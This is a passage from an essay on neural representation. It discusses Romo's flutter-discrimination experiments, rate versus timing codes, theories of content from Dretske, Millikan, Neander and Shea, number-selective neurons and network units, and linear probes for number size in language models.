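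Stimulation experiments in general do not persuade Brette. In a commentary, Huetz and colleagues pointed out that stimulating the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds and that stimulating the visual cortex biases what they see. Brette replies that nobody doubts that neural activity has effects, and that the dispute is over whether the coding metaphor describes causes in the brain correctly. He compares the problem to a car park with ten spaces for twelve employees. Coming earlier does cause any one employee to find a space. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, but two people would still have no space.

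In Romo's experiment, the researchers varied the frequency of the current pulses in small steps, and the animals' choices changed as they would have for vibrations of those frequencies. This shows that the frequency of the pulses affected the choices, not just that activity in the stimulated patch of cortex had some effect. But this one intervention doesn't reveal the whole mechanism. It doesn't show how the brain stores the first frequency or compares it with the second, and the current excites a patch of cortex rather than a single chosen cell.

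### Rate, timing and strength

Cells in area 3b fire in time with a flutter vibration, so a later process could get the vibration's frequency from either the average number of spikes a second or the regular interval between bursts. To separate these, Romo's group also used irregular trains of pulses with the same average frequency as the regular ones. If the monkeys had relied on the regular interval, irregular pulses should have confused them, but the results were almost identical. This is strong evidence against the regular interval and in favour of something like an average rate. It doesn't distinguish the rate from a simple count of pulses, because a higher rate always means a higher count when trains last equally long.

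A related experiment used flutter that monkeys heard. *Neural codes for perceptual discrimination of acoustic flutter* reports that cells in the auditory cortex carried the frequency in both their firing rates and their rhythm. An observer using only the rates could distinguish two frequencies about as well as the monkeys could, while one using the rhythm could distinguish smaller differences. The rhythm therefore passes the test that Victor and Nirenberg describe, which is to transmit at least as much information as the behaviour requires. But the monkeys performed about as well as the rates alone would allow, which suggests that they didn't use the rhythm.

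In *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, Harvey, Saal and colleagues (2013) recorded 211 cortical cells in awake macaques while vibrating the skin of the hand at 50 to 800 Hz. The cells fired faster when the vibration had a larger amplitude, but above 100 Hz their firing rates hardly depended on its frequency. The timing of their spikes did depend on frequency. Some cells tended to fire at a particular point in each cycle even at 800 Hz, which requires sub-millisecond precision. In area 3b, 86% of the cells showed some timing of this sort, but only 3% did in area 2, which is further along the pathway.

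Harvey and colleagues also gave people pairs of complex vibrations and asked them to rate how different the two felt. The firing rates of the monkeys' cells accounted for 41% of the variation in these ratings, and rates and timing together accounted for 67%. This suggests that timing affects what people feel, but it is weaker evidence than the pulses provide, because nobody manipulated the timing. The researchers note that it would be more conclusive to show that random fluctuations in timing go with changes in the same animal's perception. *Tapping Into the Language of Touch* favours an important role for timing but concedes that half a century of research has found no clear mechanism in the cortex for reading frequency from timing.

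A fast rate in area 3b can thus accompany a higher frequency in the flutter range or a larger amplitude above it. This makes it less clear what the monkeys were comparing. If faster pulses felt stronger, a monkey could succeed by choosing the stronger sensation. *The frequency of cortical microstimulation shapes artificial touch* (Callier, Brantly and colleagues, 2019) tested whether monkeys could tell a change in pulse frequency from a change in strength. They could with some electrodes, where frequency seemed to alter the quality of the sensation, but not with others.

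*Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex* reports how two people with spinal cord injuries described what they felt when electrodes stimulated that part of the brain. A larger current felt stronger on every electrode tested. Faster pulses felt stronger on some electrodes and weaker on others, and the quality of the sensation differed too. Because a faster rate doesn't always feel stronger, it is risky to assume that Romo's monkeys were judging strength, though the human results don't show that they were judging frequency.

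### Is the receptor only a relay?

Even if the rate in area 3b does guide the choice, Ramsey would say that calling it a representation adds nothing to the explanation. He compares receptors to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its job is to do so and set off the cartridge, but we can explain the gun without supposing that the pin represents the trigger. On his view, a touch neuron is likewise a causal relay that carries an effect from the skin to the muscles that press the button.

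On Artiga's liberal view, a great many simple states are representations, including activity in the cells that carry signals out of the eye. Critics like Ramsey find this conclusion absurd, but Artiga accepts it. He argues that the best theories of content imply it, and that a feeling that only sophisticated brains represent things is a poor reason to reject those theories. He can also say that representations play a modest role in simple systems, without the richer thought we associate with the word in people.

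The vibration task gives some reason to doubt Ramsey's comparison. When a monkey feels a second vibration of 20 Hz, it should answer "faster" if the first was 12 Hz and "slower" if the first was 28 Hz. A fixed link from the second vibration to the button could not produce both answers. Some state has to preserve the first frequency after that vibration has stopped, and it is natural to describe that state as standing in for something no longer there. Ramsey could reply that this argument supports a representation in memory but leaves the cells in area 3b as relays. That seems fair, because in the study of heard flutter, the auditory cells carried the frequency while the sound was playing but not while the monkey was remembering it or deciding.

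The heart is a test case for the liberal view. Its cells fire faster during a run, and the faster beat supplies the extra blood that running requires, so their firing varies with exertion and has suitable effects. Someone with Artiga's view could accept that the cells represent a need for blood. Someone who found that too generous could require a longer route between signal and action, or require that the signal can be combined with others, as when two vibrations are compared. Either answer is better than excluding the heart by stipulation, as Brette complained that Schultz and Gava did.

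### What the pulses represent

Use alone doesn't provide a standard of correctness. Function-based theories derive the standard from the state's history, but they differ over which part matters.

On Dretske's theory, the firing rate in Romo's monkeys should indicate the frequency of a vibration, because training gave the rate control over their choices on account of its link to that frequency. Millikan starts from the mechanisms that use the state, and takes its content to be the condition that had to hold for them to succeed in the way they normally did in the past. The philosopher Karen Neander starts from the mechanism that produces the state, and asks what it has the function of responding to. In the dispute about the frog, Millikan's approach tends to favour *food*, which the frog needs when it snaps, and Neander's favours *small, dark and moving*, which its visual system responds to.

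According to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), an outcome is a function of a system if the system achieves it reliably in varied circumstances, and if natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival has helped to stabilise it. On this account, the content of a state is the condition whose correlation with the state helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. For the monkeys, the outcome is the correct choice, which reward has stabilised.

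These theories also apply to the electrical pulses, as when a monkey feels a vibration of 20 Hz and then receives 30 pulses a second in the cortex while nothing vibrates against its finger. The result is clearest on Neander's theory. The cells misrepresent because their function is to respond to vibrations on that part of the skin, and they are responding to a current. Dretske's theory gives the same result, provided that training with real vibrations established the cells' function. On Millikan's theory, the signal is false because the usual explanation of the monkey's past successes involves a vibration, and here there is none.

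The monkey still chooses correctly, because 30 Hz is higher than 20 Hz. If the rate has the content "the fingertip is vibrating at 30 Hz", the monkey succeeds through a false representation, which has the right frequency but the wrong location and cause. Yetman's point that misrepresentation need not lead to failure applies here, though the success depends on the experimenter having arranged for the pulses to count as the second stimulus.

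On Shea's account, the firing rate would be wrong on the first day of stimulation, when the monkeys had experienced only real vibrations. But if they receive a reward for ranking the pulses correctly, over many sessions the correlation between firing and pulse frequency will itself help to explain why the behaviour persists. The rate could then come to represent the frequency of the second stimulus, whether a probe on the skin or a current in the brain provided it, and would no longer be wrong. A monkey might press the same button before and after this change, so its choices would not show when the content had changed, and there may be no exact moment at which it did.

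Engineers hope to send signals from an artificial hand to the somatosensory cortex so that its user can feel what it touches. At first, a pulse train may produce a sensation of pressure on a biological finger that nothing is pressing. If the user learns to use that sensation to adjust the artificial hand's grip, the learning gives the cortical activity a new function. On Shea's account, the activity could then correctly represent pressure on the artificial finger. A theory that considered only how the sensory system evolved would still count that representation as an error every time.

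When the pulses replace the second vibration, the monkey's choice changes with the first vibration as it should if the second were a real vibration of 30 Hz. A critic could object that this shows only that currents cause behaviour, as a shock to the leg causes a twitch, but the choice would be appropriate to a particular state of the world and the twitch wouldn't. Piccinini, in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, regards such laboratory manipulations as evidence that neural representations are real, and he requires that a representation be able to occur when its target is absent. The pulses show that the firing rate in area 3b meets this requirement. They don't show whether its content concerns a vibration, a rate of contact with the skin or the frequency of a stimulus.

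### The difference between two rates

On Shea's view, the relation between two bee dances has no content because no bee compares them. The vibration task, however, requires a comparison between two stimuli. *Factors Affecting Frequency Discrimination of Vibrotactile Stimuli* describes a principle behind much research on the senses, that an animal can tell two stimuli apart only through a difference between their neural representations. This principle does not by itself show that the difference is a further representation, with a content such as "8 Hz faster".

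In a simplified cortex where the firing rate in spikes per second equals the vibration frequency in hertz, vibrations of 20 and then 28 Hz produce rates of 20 and 28. If both rates are 5 too low, at 15 and 23, each misrepresents its own vibration, but the difference is still 8 and the monkey still chooses correctly. Success requires only that the relation between the rates be right, which is a good argument for giving that relation a content of its own.

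Brette would disagree. When the commentators Lehky and Sereno proposed that the brain uses relations between patterns of activity, he answered that the patterns do not represent the relation but "only instantiate it", and that it is the observer who notices it. His answer works for the bee dances. But in the monkey, some mechanism must respond to whether the second rate is higher than the first, since the choice depends on it. If each frequency still had its own rate but the rates no longer followed the order of the frequencies, a mechanism that compared the rates would fail. The relation between the rates therefore passes the test that the dances fail, and on Shea's definition it can stand for the relation between the vibrations.

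It doesn't follow that the difference between two firing rates is a separate vehicle, since an experimenter cannot change it without changing at least one of the rates. A separate vehicle would be a further physical state that could go wrong by itself. Such a state appears when a cell subtracts one rate from the other. If the cell fires at 30 spikes a second, plus one for each hertz of difference between two vibrations, it will fire at 38 for vibrations of 20 and 28 Hz, and also for 12 and 20 Hz. The gap between the frequencies can be recovered from its rate, but the frequencies themselves cannot. Maley describes analogue computers that add two numbers by adding two voltages. There too, the result is a new voltage, which can be faulty when both inputs are correct.

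When the frequencies of two successive vibrations are compared, some neurons in the ventral premotor cortex respond during the second vibration to a combination of both. *Synaptic dynamics and decision making* (Deco, Rolls and Romo, 2010) models how this could happen. In the model, the first vibration temporarily strengthens certain connections between neurons, so the response to the second depends on the first. These combined responses then feed the network that makes the decision. If the model is right, the first frequency can be stored as a change in the strength of connections, and the brain doesn't need to hold two firing rates at once and subtract one from the other. The premotor cell's firing rate would still be a graded vehicle for content, and an experimenter could test that content by changing the rate while leaving the earlier signals alone.

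## Neurons and network units that respond to number

No sense organ has receptors for number, as the skin has for pressure and vibration, so a brain that responds to number has to derive it from other signals. *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude* (Nieder and Miller, 2003) gives the example of two bicycles and two cows, which look nothing alike but are equal in number. Many animals and human infants can estimate number without counting, an ability psychologists call the number sense, or the approximate number system. How easily they can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, so 5 and 10 are about as easy to distinguish as 10 and 20. This is Weber's law, which also holds for many judgements about sensory qualities such as brightness.

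Researchers have reported two codes for number in single neurons. In a monotonic code, a cell's firing rate only rises, or only falls, as the number of items grows. In a peaked code, each cell fires fastest for a preferred number, such as four, and more slowly the further the number of items is from it.

### Rates that rise or fall

Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded from 57 neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps direct the eyes. Each monkey stared at a central point while 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots appeared on one side of it for 400 milliseconds, and then looked at a target on the other side. The experimenters put the dots where the neuron was sensitive and the target where it was not, to keep the response to the dots separate from the plan to move the eyes.

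Fourteen cells fired faster when there were more dots, and 17 fired more slowly. From 2 to 32 dots, the average rate rose by about 22 spikes a second in the rising cells and fell by about 20 in the falling cells. The rates of the falling cells followed the logarithm of the number of dots slightly better than the number itself, while neither scale was clearly better for the rising cells.

In each block of trials, one number appeared half the time and brought a standard reward, while the other numbers brought a larger one. The cells responded similarly to eight dots whether eight was common or rare, so the expected reward does not explain the result.

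There is much less evidence that the monkeys used these firing rates. They were rewarded for looking at the target whether or not they had noticed the dots. But they looked about 6 milliseconds sooner when the number was furthest from the common one, which suggests that they noticed it. The cells that fired less as the number of dots rose may not represent number. Roitman and colleagues suggest that each dot could act as a possible place to look, so that having more dots weakens the intention to look at any one of them.

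Monotonic codes also occur in birds. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* reports recordings from 467 neurons in pigeons that were discriminating numbers of items. Responses varied with number in 191 of the neurons, rising as number increased in 155 and falling in 36.

### Cells with a preferred number

In Nieder and Miller's task, two monkeys saw between one and five dots, waited a second, and then saw another display. They had to release a lever if both displays had the same number of dots. Of 352 cells in the prefrontal cortex, 131 had a preferred number while the first display was visible, and 111 had one during the delay.

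The shapes of the tuning curves are evidence about whether the brain's scale for number is linear or logarithmic. Either scale could explain why larger numbers are harder to tell apart. On a linear scale, the responses to larger numbers could spread more widely, while on a logarithmic scale the spread could be the same everywhere because larger numbers lie closer together. A tuning curve should be symmetrical when plotted on the scale that the brain uses. If that scale is logarithmic, the curve will slope more gently on the side of the larger numbers when plotted on a linear axis.

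Nieder and Miller fitted symmetrical bell curves to the cells' average responses on four scales and scored the fit, with 1 being perfect. During the first display, the fit was 0.72 on the linear scale, 0.83 and 0.86 on two moderately compressed scales, and 0.89 on the logarithmic scale. During the delay, it ranged from 0.84 on the linear scale to 0.96 on the logarithmic scale. They concede that the differences are small. This is to be expected, because a slightly skewed curve resembles a symmetrical one.

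In *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, Nieder and Merten extended the task from five numbers to a range reaching 30 dots. They recorded 519 prefrontal cells, of which 150 were selective for number during the display and 138 during the delay. Each number used was preferred by some cells. On a linear scale, the standard deviation of the tuning curves grew by about 0.38 for each extra item in the preferred number, so it was nearly four items larger for cells preferring 20 than for cells preferring 10. On a logarithmic scale, the width was almost constant. But the two moderately compressed scales did not fit significantly worse than the logarithmic one, so the evidence for a compressed scale is stronger than for an exactly logarithmic one.

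Cells that respond most to the smallest or largest number tested could belong to a monotonic code. Nieder and Merten argue that theirs did not, because the cells preferring 1 or 30 had narrower tuning curves than average, whereas cells in a monotonic code should have had broader ones. In the vibration experiments of the previous section, prefrontal cells had only monotonic responses. One proposal is that the code depends on the task, with a monotonic code favoured for judging which of two quantities is larger and a peaked code for judging whether they are the same. The two codes may also be successive stages of processing, since several models derive peaked responses from monotonic ones.

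Behaviour gives some indirect evidence for a peaked code in people. In *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity*, people who had been looking at 50 dots underestimated smaller numbers and overestimated larger ones. If looking at 50 dots tires the channels tuned to numbers near 50, estimates should shift away from 50 in both directions. Under the rival opponent code, they should shift in only one direction.

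Single-neuron recordings in people come from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, while nine patients did simple sums. About 16% of the neurons were selective for the number of dots, from one to five, and 3% for written numerals. Responses to dots declined gradually with distance from the preferred number, while responses to numerals dropped abruptly and differed little between near and distant numbers, a pattern closer to a nominal code.

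Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, analysed 801 neurons in 17 patients who judged whether numbers from 0 to 9 were odd or even. Of the 121 neurons selective for the number of dots, 25 fired most for an empty display. These 25 also fired more for one dot than for two, as expected if they represent zero as a quantity just below one rather than as a separate category of "nothing there". However, the activity of the whole population showed a gap between the empty display and displays of one to four dots.

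### Similar patterns in different cells

In a monotonic code, a single cell's firing rates can form an organised family, because similar rates go with similar numbers. In a peaked code they cannot, because a cell that prefers four may fire at the same rate for two dots as for eight. We have to look at several cells together to find the graded code. The invented cells below fire at 20 spikes a second for their preferred number, at 10 for half or double that number, and not at all for more distant numbers.

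| Dots in view | Cell preferring 1 | Cell preferring 2 | Cell preferring 4 | Cell preferring 8 | Cell preferring 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Adding up the absolute differences in each cell's firing rate gives a distance of 40 between the patterns for two and four dots, 40 between four and eight, and 60 between two and eight. Similar numbers therefore have similar patterns, and each doubling is an equal step, as on a logarithmic scale. The total activity is 40 spikes a second in every row, so a later cell that only added up the firing rates could not distinguish the three numbers.

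Peaked codes complicate Shea's contrast between an organised family of firing rates and a hypothetical animal that has separate detectors for flowers with 3, 7 and 11 petals, each leading to its own behaviour. A peaked code also has one cell for three and another for eleven, but the cells' responses overlap, which makes the patterns graded. Whether it works as a graded code depends on whether later processes treat overlapping patterns alike.

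There is some indirect evidence that they do. Monkeys mostly confuse neighbouring numbers, whose patterns overlap most. An animal with unrelated detectors would not be expected to confuse seven with eight more often than with three. Kutter and colleagues trained a computer program to identify the number of dots from the human cells' activity, and it was right 65.6% of the time, against 20% by chance. Most of its mistakes were also between close numbers.

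### A circuit that adds, or multiplies

Shea's main example of how an organised family is useful is a circuit of three neurons. Two of them each represent the number of items in a collection by their firing rate, and the third fires at the sum of their rates. If each item adds 2 spikes a second, collections of five and eight items give rates of 10 and 16. The third neuron then fires at 26, which represents 13 under the same rule.

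The circuit is hypothetical, and Shea notes that the real relation between rate and number is probably not quite linear. He calls the simplification harmless, and it is for his argument that organised families are useful in computation, but what this circuit computes depends on it. Suppose the rate is instead 10 log₂ *n* spikes a second, which rises by 10 with each doubling of the number. The rate is then 23.2 for five items and 30 for eight, and their sum is 53.2, the rate for 40 items. Since log 5 + log 8 = log 40, the circuit has multiplied the numbers, as a slide rule does by adding lengths.

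Even a linear relation between firing rate and number may not be enough, because neurons often fire when there is nothing to respond to. The cells that Roitman and colleagues recorded had a baseline of about 14 spikes a second. If each item adds 2 spikes a second to that baseline, a third neuron that sums the input from two such cells receives the baseline twice.

| Relation of rate to number | Rate for 5 | Rate for 8 | Sum of rates | Number with that rate |
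| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 per item | 10 | 16 | 26 | 13 |
| 2 per item, plus a baseline of 14 | 24 | 30 | 54 | 20 |
| 10 per doubling | 23.2 | 30 | 53.2 | 40 |

A circuit could still add numbers in a logarithmic code, but it would have to do something more complicated than add rates. For inputs R₁ and R₂, the third neuron would have to fire at

R₃ = 10 log₂(2^(R₁/10) + 2^(R₂/10))

For five and eight items, this gives about 37 spikes a second, the logarithmic rate for 13. In the peaked code above, adding the rates cell by cell would give the pattern for neither the sum nor the product of the two numbers. For example, the patterns for two and eight dots sum to 10, 20, 20, 20 and 10, which is not the pattern for any number.

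How the two input rates depend on the collections determines how the third rate depends on them, so a theorist cannot make the circuit add or multiply just by choosing how to interpret the rates. In the logarithmic case, the third neuron fires at 53.2 for five and eight items, for four and ten, and for two and twenty. These pairs all have a product of 40, but their sums are 13, 14 and 22, so no rule could recover the sum from the third neuron's rate. An experimenter could therefore find out which operation a circuit performs by comparing its responses to pairs of collections with equal products and pairs with equal sums.

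In the recordings described here, no one has found a neuron that acts like the third cell. Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) found activity in the human medial temporal lobe that distinguished addition from subtraction, regardless of the notation used for the instruction. This activity carries information about which operation to perform, which is different from a firing rate that varies with the answer.

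### Number, area and density

Shea's circuit could just as well be calculating the total area of the dots as their number, and Shea accepts that it is suited to both. If all the dots are the same size, the input rates correlate with area as closely as with number. For example, five dots of 3 square millimetres each cover 15 square millimetres, and eight cover 24.

To separate number from area, experimenters shrink the dots as they add more, keeping the total area constant. But this increases the total length of the dots' edges. For *n* equal dots with a total area *A*, that length is 2√(π*An*), so quadrupling the number of dots doubles it. Adding dots to a frame of fixed size also raises their density, and spreading them out to keep the density constant makes the group larger.

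No single set of displays removes every such difference, so researchers mix several. Nieder and Merten used ordinary displays, displays with equal total area and displays with equal density. They counted a cell as selective only if its response varied with number and did not differ significantly between the ordinary and controlled displays. Roitman and colleagues mixed different controls while recording from 14 of their number-sensitive cells. They found no significant effect of total area, dot size or density, and a statistical model that included these and colour fit better when they added number.

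Colour did affect the cells. Among those that fired faster for more dots, red displays produced about 15 more spikes a second than green or blue ones, while going through the whole range from 2 to 32 dots added 24. If a later process relied on one of these cells, a change of colour could easily have the same effect on it as a change in number. Using several cells that colour affects differently might prevent this.

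In 2017 Tali Leibovich and colleagues argued that number is so closely tied to continuous magnitudes such as area and density that no experiment can control them all at once, and that a general sense of magnitude may explain much of what others attribute to a sense of number. Controls can rule out any one magnitude as the whole explanation, but it is harder to rule out a system that combines several magnitudes and changes their weights with the display. Such a system could track number closely without picking out individual items.

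Another possible confound is spatial frequency, roughly how finely detailed an image is. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* points out that hearing avoids this problem, since people hear sounds one after another. But sequences have their own confounds, because a series with more beeps either lasts longer or has a faster pace. If the same cells followed the number of both dots and beeps, number would explain both responses, whereas an explanation based on area or pace would have to be different for each sense.

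Two behavioural findings also favour number. People tend to see fewer items in a display when thin lines join some of the dots, even though the lines add area and edges. This is probably because two joined dots look like one object. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, monkeys saw dots or signs and made the number of hand movements these indicated. They could not have done this just by matching the appearance of one display to another, because hand movements have no dot area or density, and the signs did not show the number as a quantity of dots.

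### Errors

If number cells represent how many items are present, they should sometimes misrepresent it, and these errors should help explain the animal's mistakes. Nieder and Merten found that when monkeys answered incorrectly, the cells' normalised response to their preferred number was about 70% of its level on correct trials. This links the cells to behaviour, but it does not show that they misrepresented the number, because a monkey that wasn't paying attention might have weaker responses and then guess.

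It would be a better example of misrepresentation if the pattern that normally occurs for five dots appeared when there were four. The study of hand movements comes closer, because the activity of the parietal cells reflected whether the monkeys would make too many movements or too few. But the error could have arisen either when the monkey saw the number or when it planned the movements. The experimenters also didn't change the cells' activity, whereas Romo's group did so by replacing a vibration with electrical pulses.

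### How exact is the content?

In 2021 the philosophers Sam Clarke and Jacob Beck defended the view that the number sense represents numbers, which drew many replies. Some of their opponents think its content is vaguer. Tyler Burge proposed in *Origins of Objectivity* that the number sense represents what he calls pure magnitudes, which do not distinguish a number of separate things from an amount of something continuous. A ratio of two to one, for example, can hold between two lengths as well as between two collections. Rafael Núñez and colleagues replied to Clarke and Beck that perceiving quantity is not enough for representing number, which in their view depends on symbols and culture. On Christopher Peacocke's account of analogue representation, which Shea draws on, magnitudes in the brain, such as firing rates, represent magnitudes in the world, including the number of items in a set.

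The system's imprecision is one reason to deny that the content is a number. A cell that responds most to 20 items also responds to 18 and 23, whereas the number 20 is exact. Clarke and Beck answer that a representation can be imprecise and still be about number, much as someone can misjudge a distance by several metres and still be judging distance. This seems right, but it leaves open how to state the content. A state that normally occurs in response to 20 dots might mean "exactly 20" and usually be slightly wrong, or mean "about 20" and be wrong less often.

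Function-based theories suggest looking at how much precision the task required. When Nieder and Merten showed monkeys 20 dots, the incorrect alternatives had 8, 14, 26 or 32, so the training never rewarded the monkeys for telling 20 from 21. "About 20" is therefore enough to explain their success, and it is hard to see how this training could have given the cells the function of indicating exactly 20. With two dots, the alternatives were one or three, so the monkeys had to tell two from its neighbours to succeed. A verbal description of the content may therefore need to be more exact for cells tuned to small numbers than for those tuned to large ones, even if one logarithmic rule covers the whole family.

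Judging whether a number is odd or even requires knowing it exactly, whatever its size, since "about seven" could be either. The University of Bonn (2023) reported that patients usually judged fewer than five dots correctly and without hesitation, but that their errors and response times steadily increased from five upwards. In *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues also found a boundary at around four in the neurons' responses, which they interpret as evidence of separate mechanisms for small and large numbers. If they are right, the disputed question of whether the number sense has exact content may have different answers for small and large numbers.

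Burge's proposal is harder to test. Weber's law applies to continuous quantities too, so we can't infer from a logarithmic code whether its content is discrete. The results with joined dots count against the idea that the system responds only to an amount of stuff, since joining dots changes the number of visible items but hardly changes the total amount. A defender of pure magnitudes could reply that the brain first picks out the items and then represents their quantity without representing it as discrete. Answering this would require finding a later process that treats quantities of items differently from continuous amounts.

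Clarke and Beck also claim that the number sense represents rational numbers, such as fractions. They cite evidence that infants and animals respond to ratios. For example, infants look longer after the proportions of two kinds of item change. A brain with a logarithmic code could detect ratios by subtraction. A cell that subtracts one logarithmic rate from another will respond the same way to eight and four items as to four and two, because both pairs differ by one doubling. If something then uses that cell's firing, it is reasonable to say that the cell represents "twice as many". But this may not amount to representing the number 2 as a ratio, alongside other fractions, because a system could respond to ratios without being able to add them, or to treat a ratio as the same type of quantity as the number of dots.

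### Number units in vision networks

In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder reported units with preferred numbers in an artificial network that had been trained to classify objects in photographs, but not to judge number. Two years later Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported number-selective units in untrained networks. Their finding counts against an obvious explanation of the earlier result, that learning to recognise objects had produced a sense of number as a by-product.

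*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, a 2020 conference abstract by Jang, Kim and colleagues from the same group, describes one way to make such a network. The researchers took AlexNet, an image classifier, and shuffled the weights within the filters of each convolutional layer. Shuffling keeps the weight values but destroys the visual patterns that the filters learned in training. When the researchers showed the network images of 1 to 30 dots, they still found units tuned to number. They used several sets of displays to check that the responses did not depend on other visual properties.

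*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, which summarises the 2019 and 2021 studies, reports that both traced the tuned units to weighted sums of units whose responses rise with number and units whose responses fall. Such a sum can peak at an intermediate number. In an invented example, one unit's activation for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dots is 0, 6, 9, 10 and 10, and another's is 10, 10, 9, 6 and 0. Their sum is 10, 16, 18, 16 and 10, so a unit that adds them responds most to four dots. If the connection from the rising unit is four times as strong, the sum becomes 10, 34, 45, 46 and 40, and the unit responds most to eight. Random weights will produce many such mixtures, as long as some earlier units respond more to crowded images and others respond less.

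Training seems to make a difference. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* compared the final hidden layer of a network before and after it learned to classify objects. The untrained network already had number-selective units, including some that preferred an empty display. But too many of its units preferred the smallest or largest numbers, which suggests that they were really monotonic, and their average responses varied more. The trained network had more units with a true peak, which made it more like the brain, where preferences for intermediate numbers are more common.

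A different kind of training can favour a monotonic code. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes a network that Stoianov and Zorzi trained to reconstruct images containing up to 32 objects. Some of its units responded monotonically to number and others to size. According to the review, this suggests that a system can extract number without cells that each have a preferred number.

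The untrained networks show that a tuning curve establishes little about content. A unit in a shuffled network can carry information about number, respond most strongly to four dots, and pass the usual checks on area and density. But neither learning nor evolution has given it a task, so on function-based theories its response to five dots cannot be an error. Nothing has ever depended on whether four or five dots were present, so it would be odd to say that the unit mistakes five for four.

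The objection also applies, though less strongly, to the network trained on photographs, because that network has the task of naming objects. Its number units might help with this task, since the number of similar parts could distinguish one kind of object from another. Or they might have the same origin as the units in the shuffled network and contribute nothing useful. Researchers could test this by disabling the number units and comparing the effect on classification with the effect of disabling other units that are equally active. If the network then confused objects that differ mainly in their number of parts, researchers could reasonably say that the units represented number. If its performance stayed the same, the tuning would show only that a researcher can work out the number from the units' activity.

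Jang and colleagues also cite recordings of number-selective cells in monkeys that had never learned a number task. Evolution might have shaped these cells to respond to number, which would give them a function before any training. Another possible explanation, based on the shuffled networks, is that some cells in any large visual system will prefer a number by chance. Learning could still put those cells to use later, just as researchers could train a new output layer to judge number from the units of a shuffled network. If feedback then strengthened the connections that gave correct answers, the units could acquire a function, and perhaps content, without any change in their tuning curves.

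## The size of numbers in language models

The number neurons described in the previous section respond to items that an animal can see or hear, but a language model receives only text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the token for 7 is no larger than the token for 2. Some models receive 580 as one token, and others receive one token for each digit. If a model has a graded code for the size of numbers, it acquired that code by learning to predict text.

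The usual way to look for one is to fit a linear probe. Suppose a layer produces 4,096 activations, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆, when the model has just read the last token of a number. The probe is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

To find the weights, researchers collect the activations for many numbers *x* and choose the values of w and b that minimise

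Σ (log₂ *x* − prediction)² + λ Σ w²

This method is called ridge regression. The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the true values. The second grows with the size of the weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the examples, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The probe predicts the logarithm of each number because the numbers may range from tens to billions, and the largest would otherwise dominate the errors. The researchers then test the probe on examples they did not use to fit it.

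In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) applied this method to seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). The models read questions about which of two numbers is larger, with one number in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². The study used 8,000 questions to fit the probes, 1,600 to choose the layer and other settings, and 1,600 for the final test. In Mistral-7B, the best probe had a median error of about 2.3%.

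On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was about 19%, or a quarter of a doubling, and the probe accounted for only about half of the variation in log size. Yuchi and colleagues say the smaller error was possible only because the probes had overfitted to the fixed wording of the questions. They also suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, and that a model may use different sets of directions for different roles.

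### How a probe can succeed too easily

A straight line could not fit the scrambled touch code in the first section because it had only one firing rate from which to predict the pressure. With more activations, a weighted sum can fit almost anything. For example, with two activations, a probe can adjust two weights and a constant, which is normally enough to match any three numbers exactly, in any order.

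*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, provides an extreme example. Its probes predicted the log sizes of only 26 numbers from 4,096 activations, and they fitted perfectly at every layer. They would have fitted 26 random values just as well. Cacioli acknowledges that the perfect fit reflects the number of activations and not the quality of the code.

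The basic protection is to test a probe on numbers not used in its training. If sizes were assigned to numerals at random, no probe could predict the size of a new numeral, so success on new numbers requires some regularity in the activations. Shea claims a similar advantage for the bee dance, where the rule covers a number of waggles that has never occurred before.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given. To measure that capacity, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When they probed for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective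 than more complex ones of similar accuracy.

For quantities, errors are more convenient than accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values among the items and calculates

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task ÷ error on the shuffled task)

An error of 2 on the real values and 10 on the shuffled ones gives a reduction of 0.8. A probe that does no better on the real values scores zero.

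However, random labels do not always isolate the probe's contribution. If activations identify the word, they also carry information about any label assigned to that word, including a random one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks because a probing method that looked selective on another test still scored 74% on random labels.

Shuffling also does little to rule out a particular rival explanation. A probe that used only the length of a numeral would do much better on real sizes than on shuffled ones, because longer whole numbers are larger. A control designed around the suspected confound is better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one to test whether its probes detect only a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It gives all the states at each position the same random label and measures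 how much better the probes do on the real labels.

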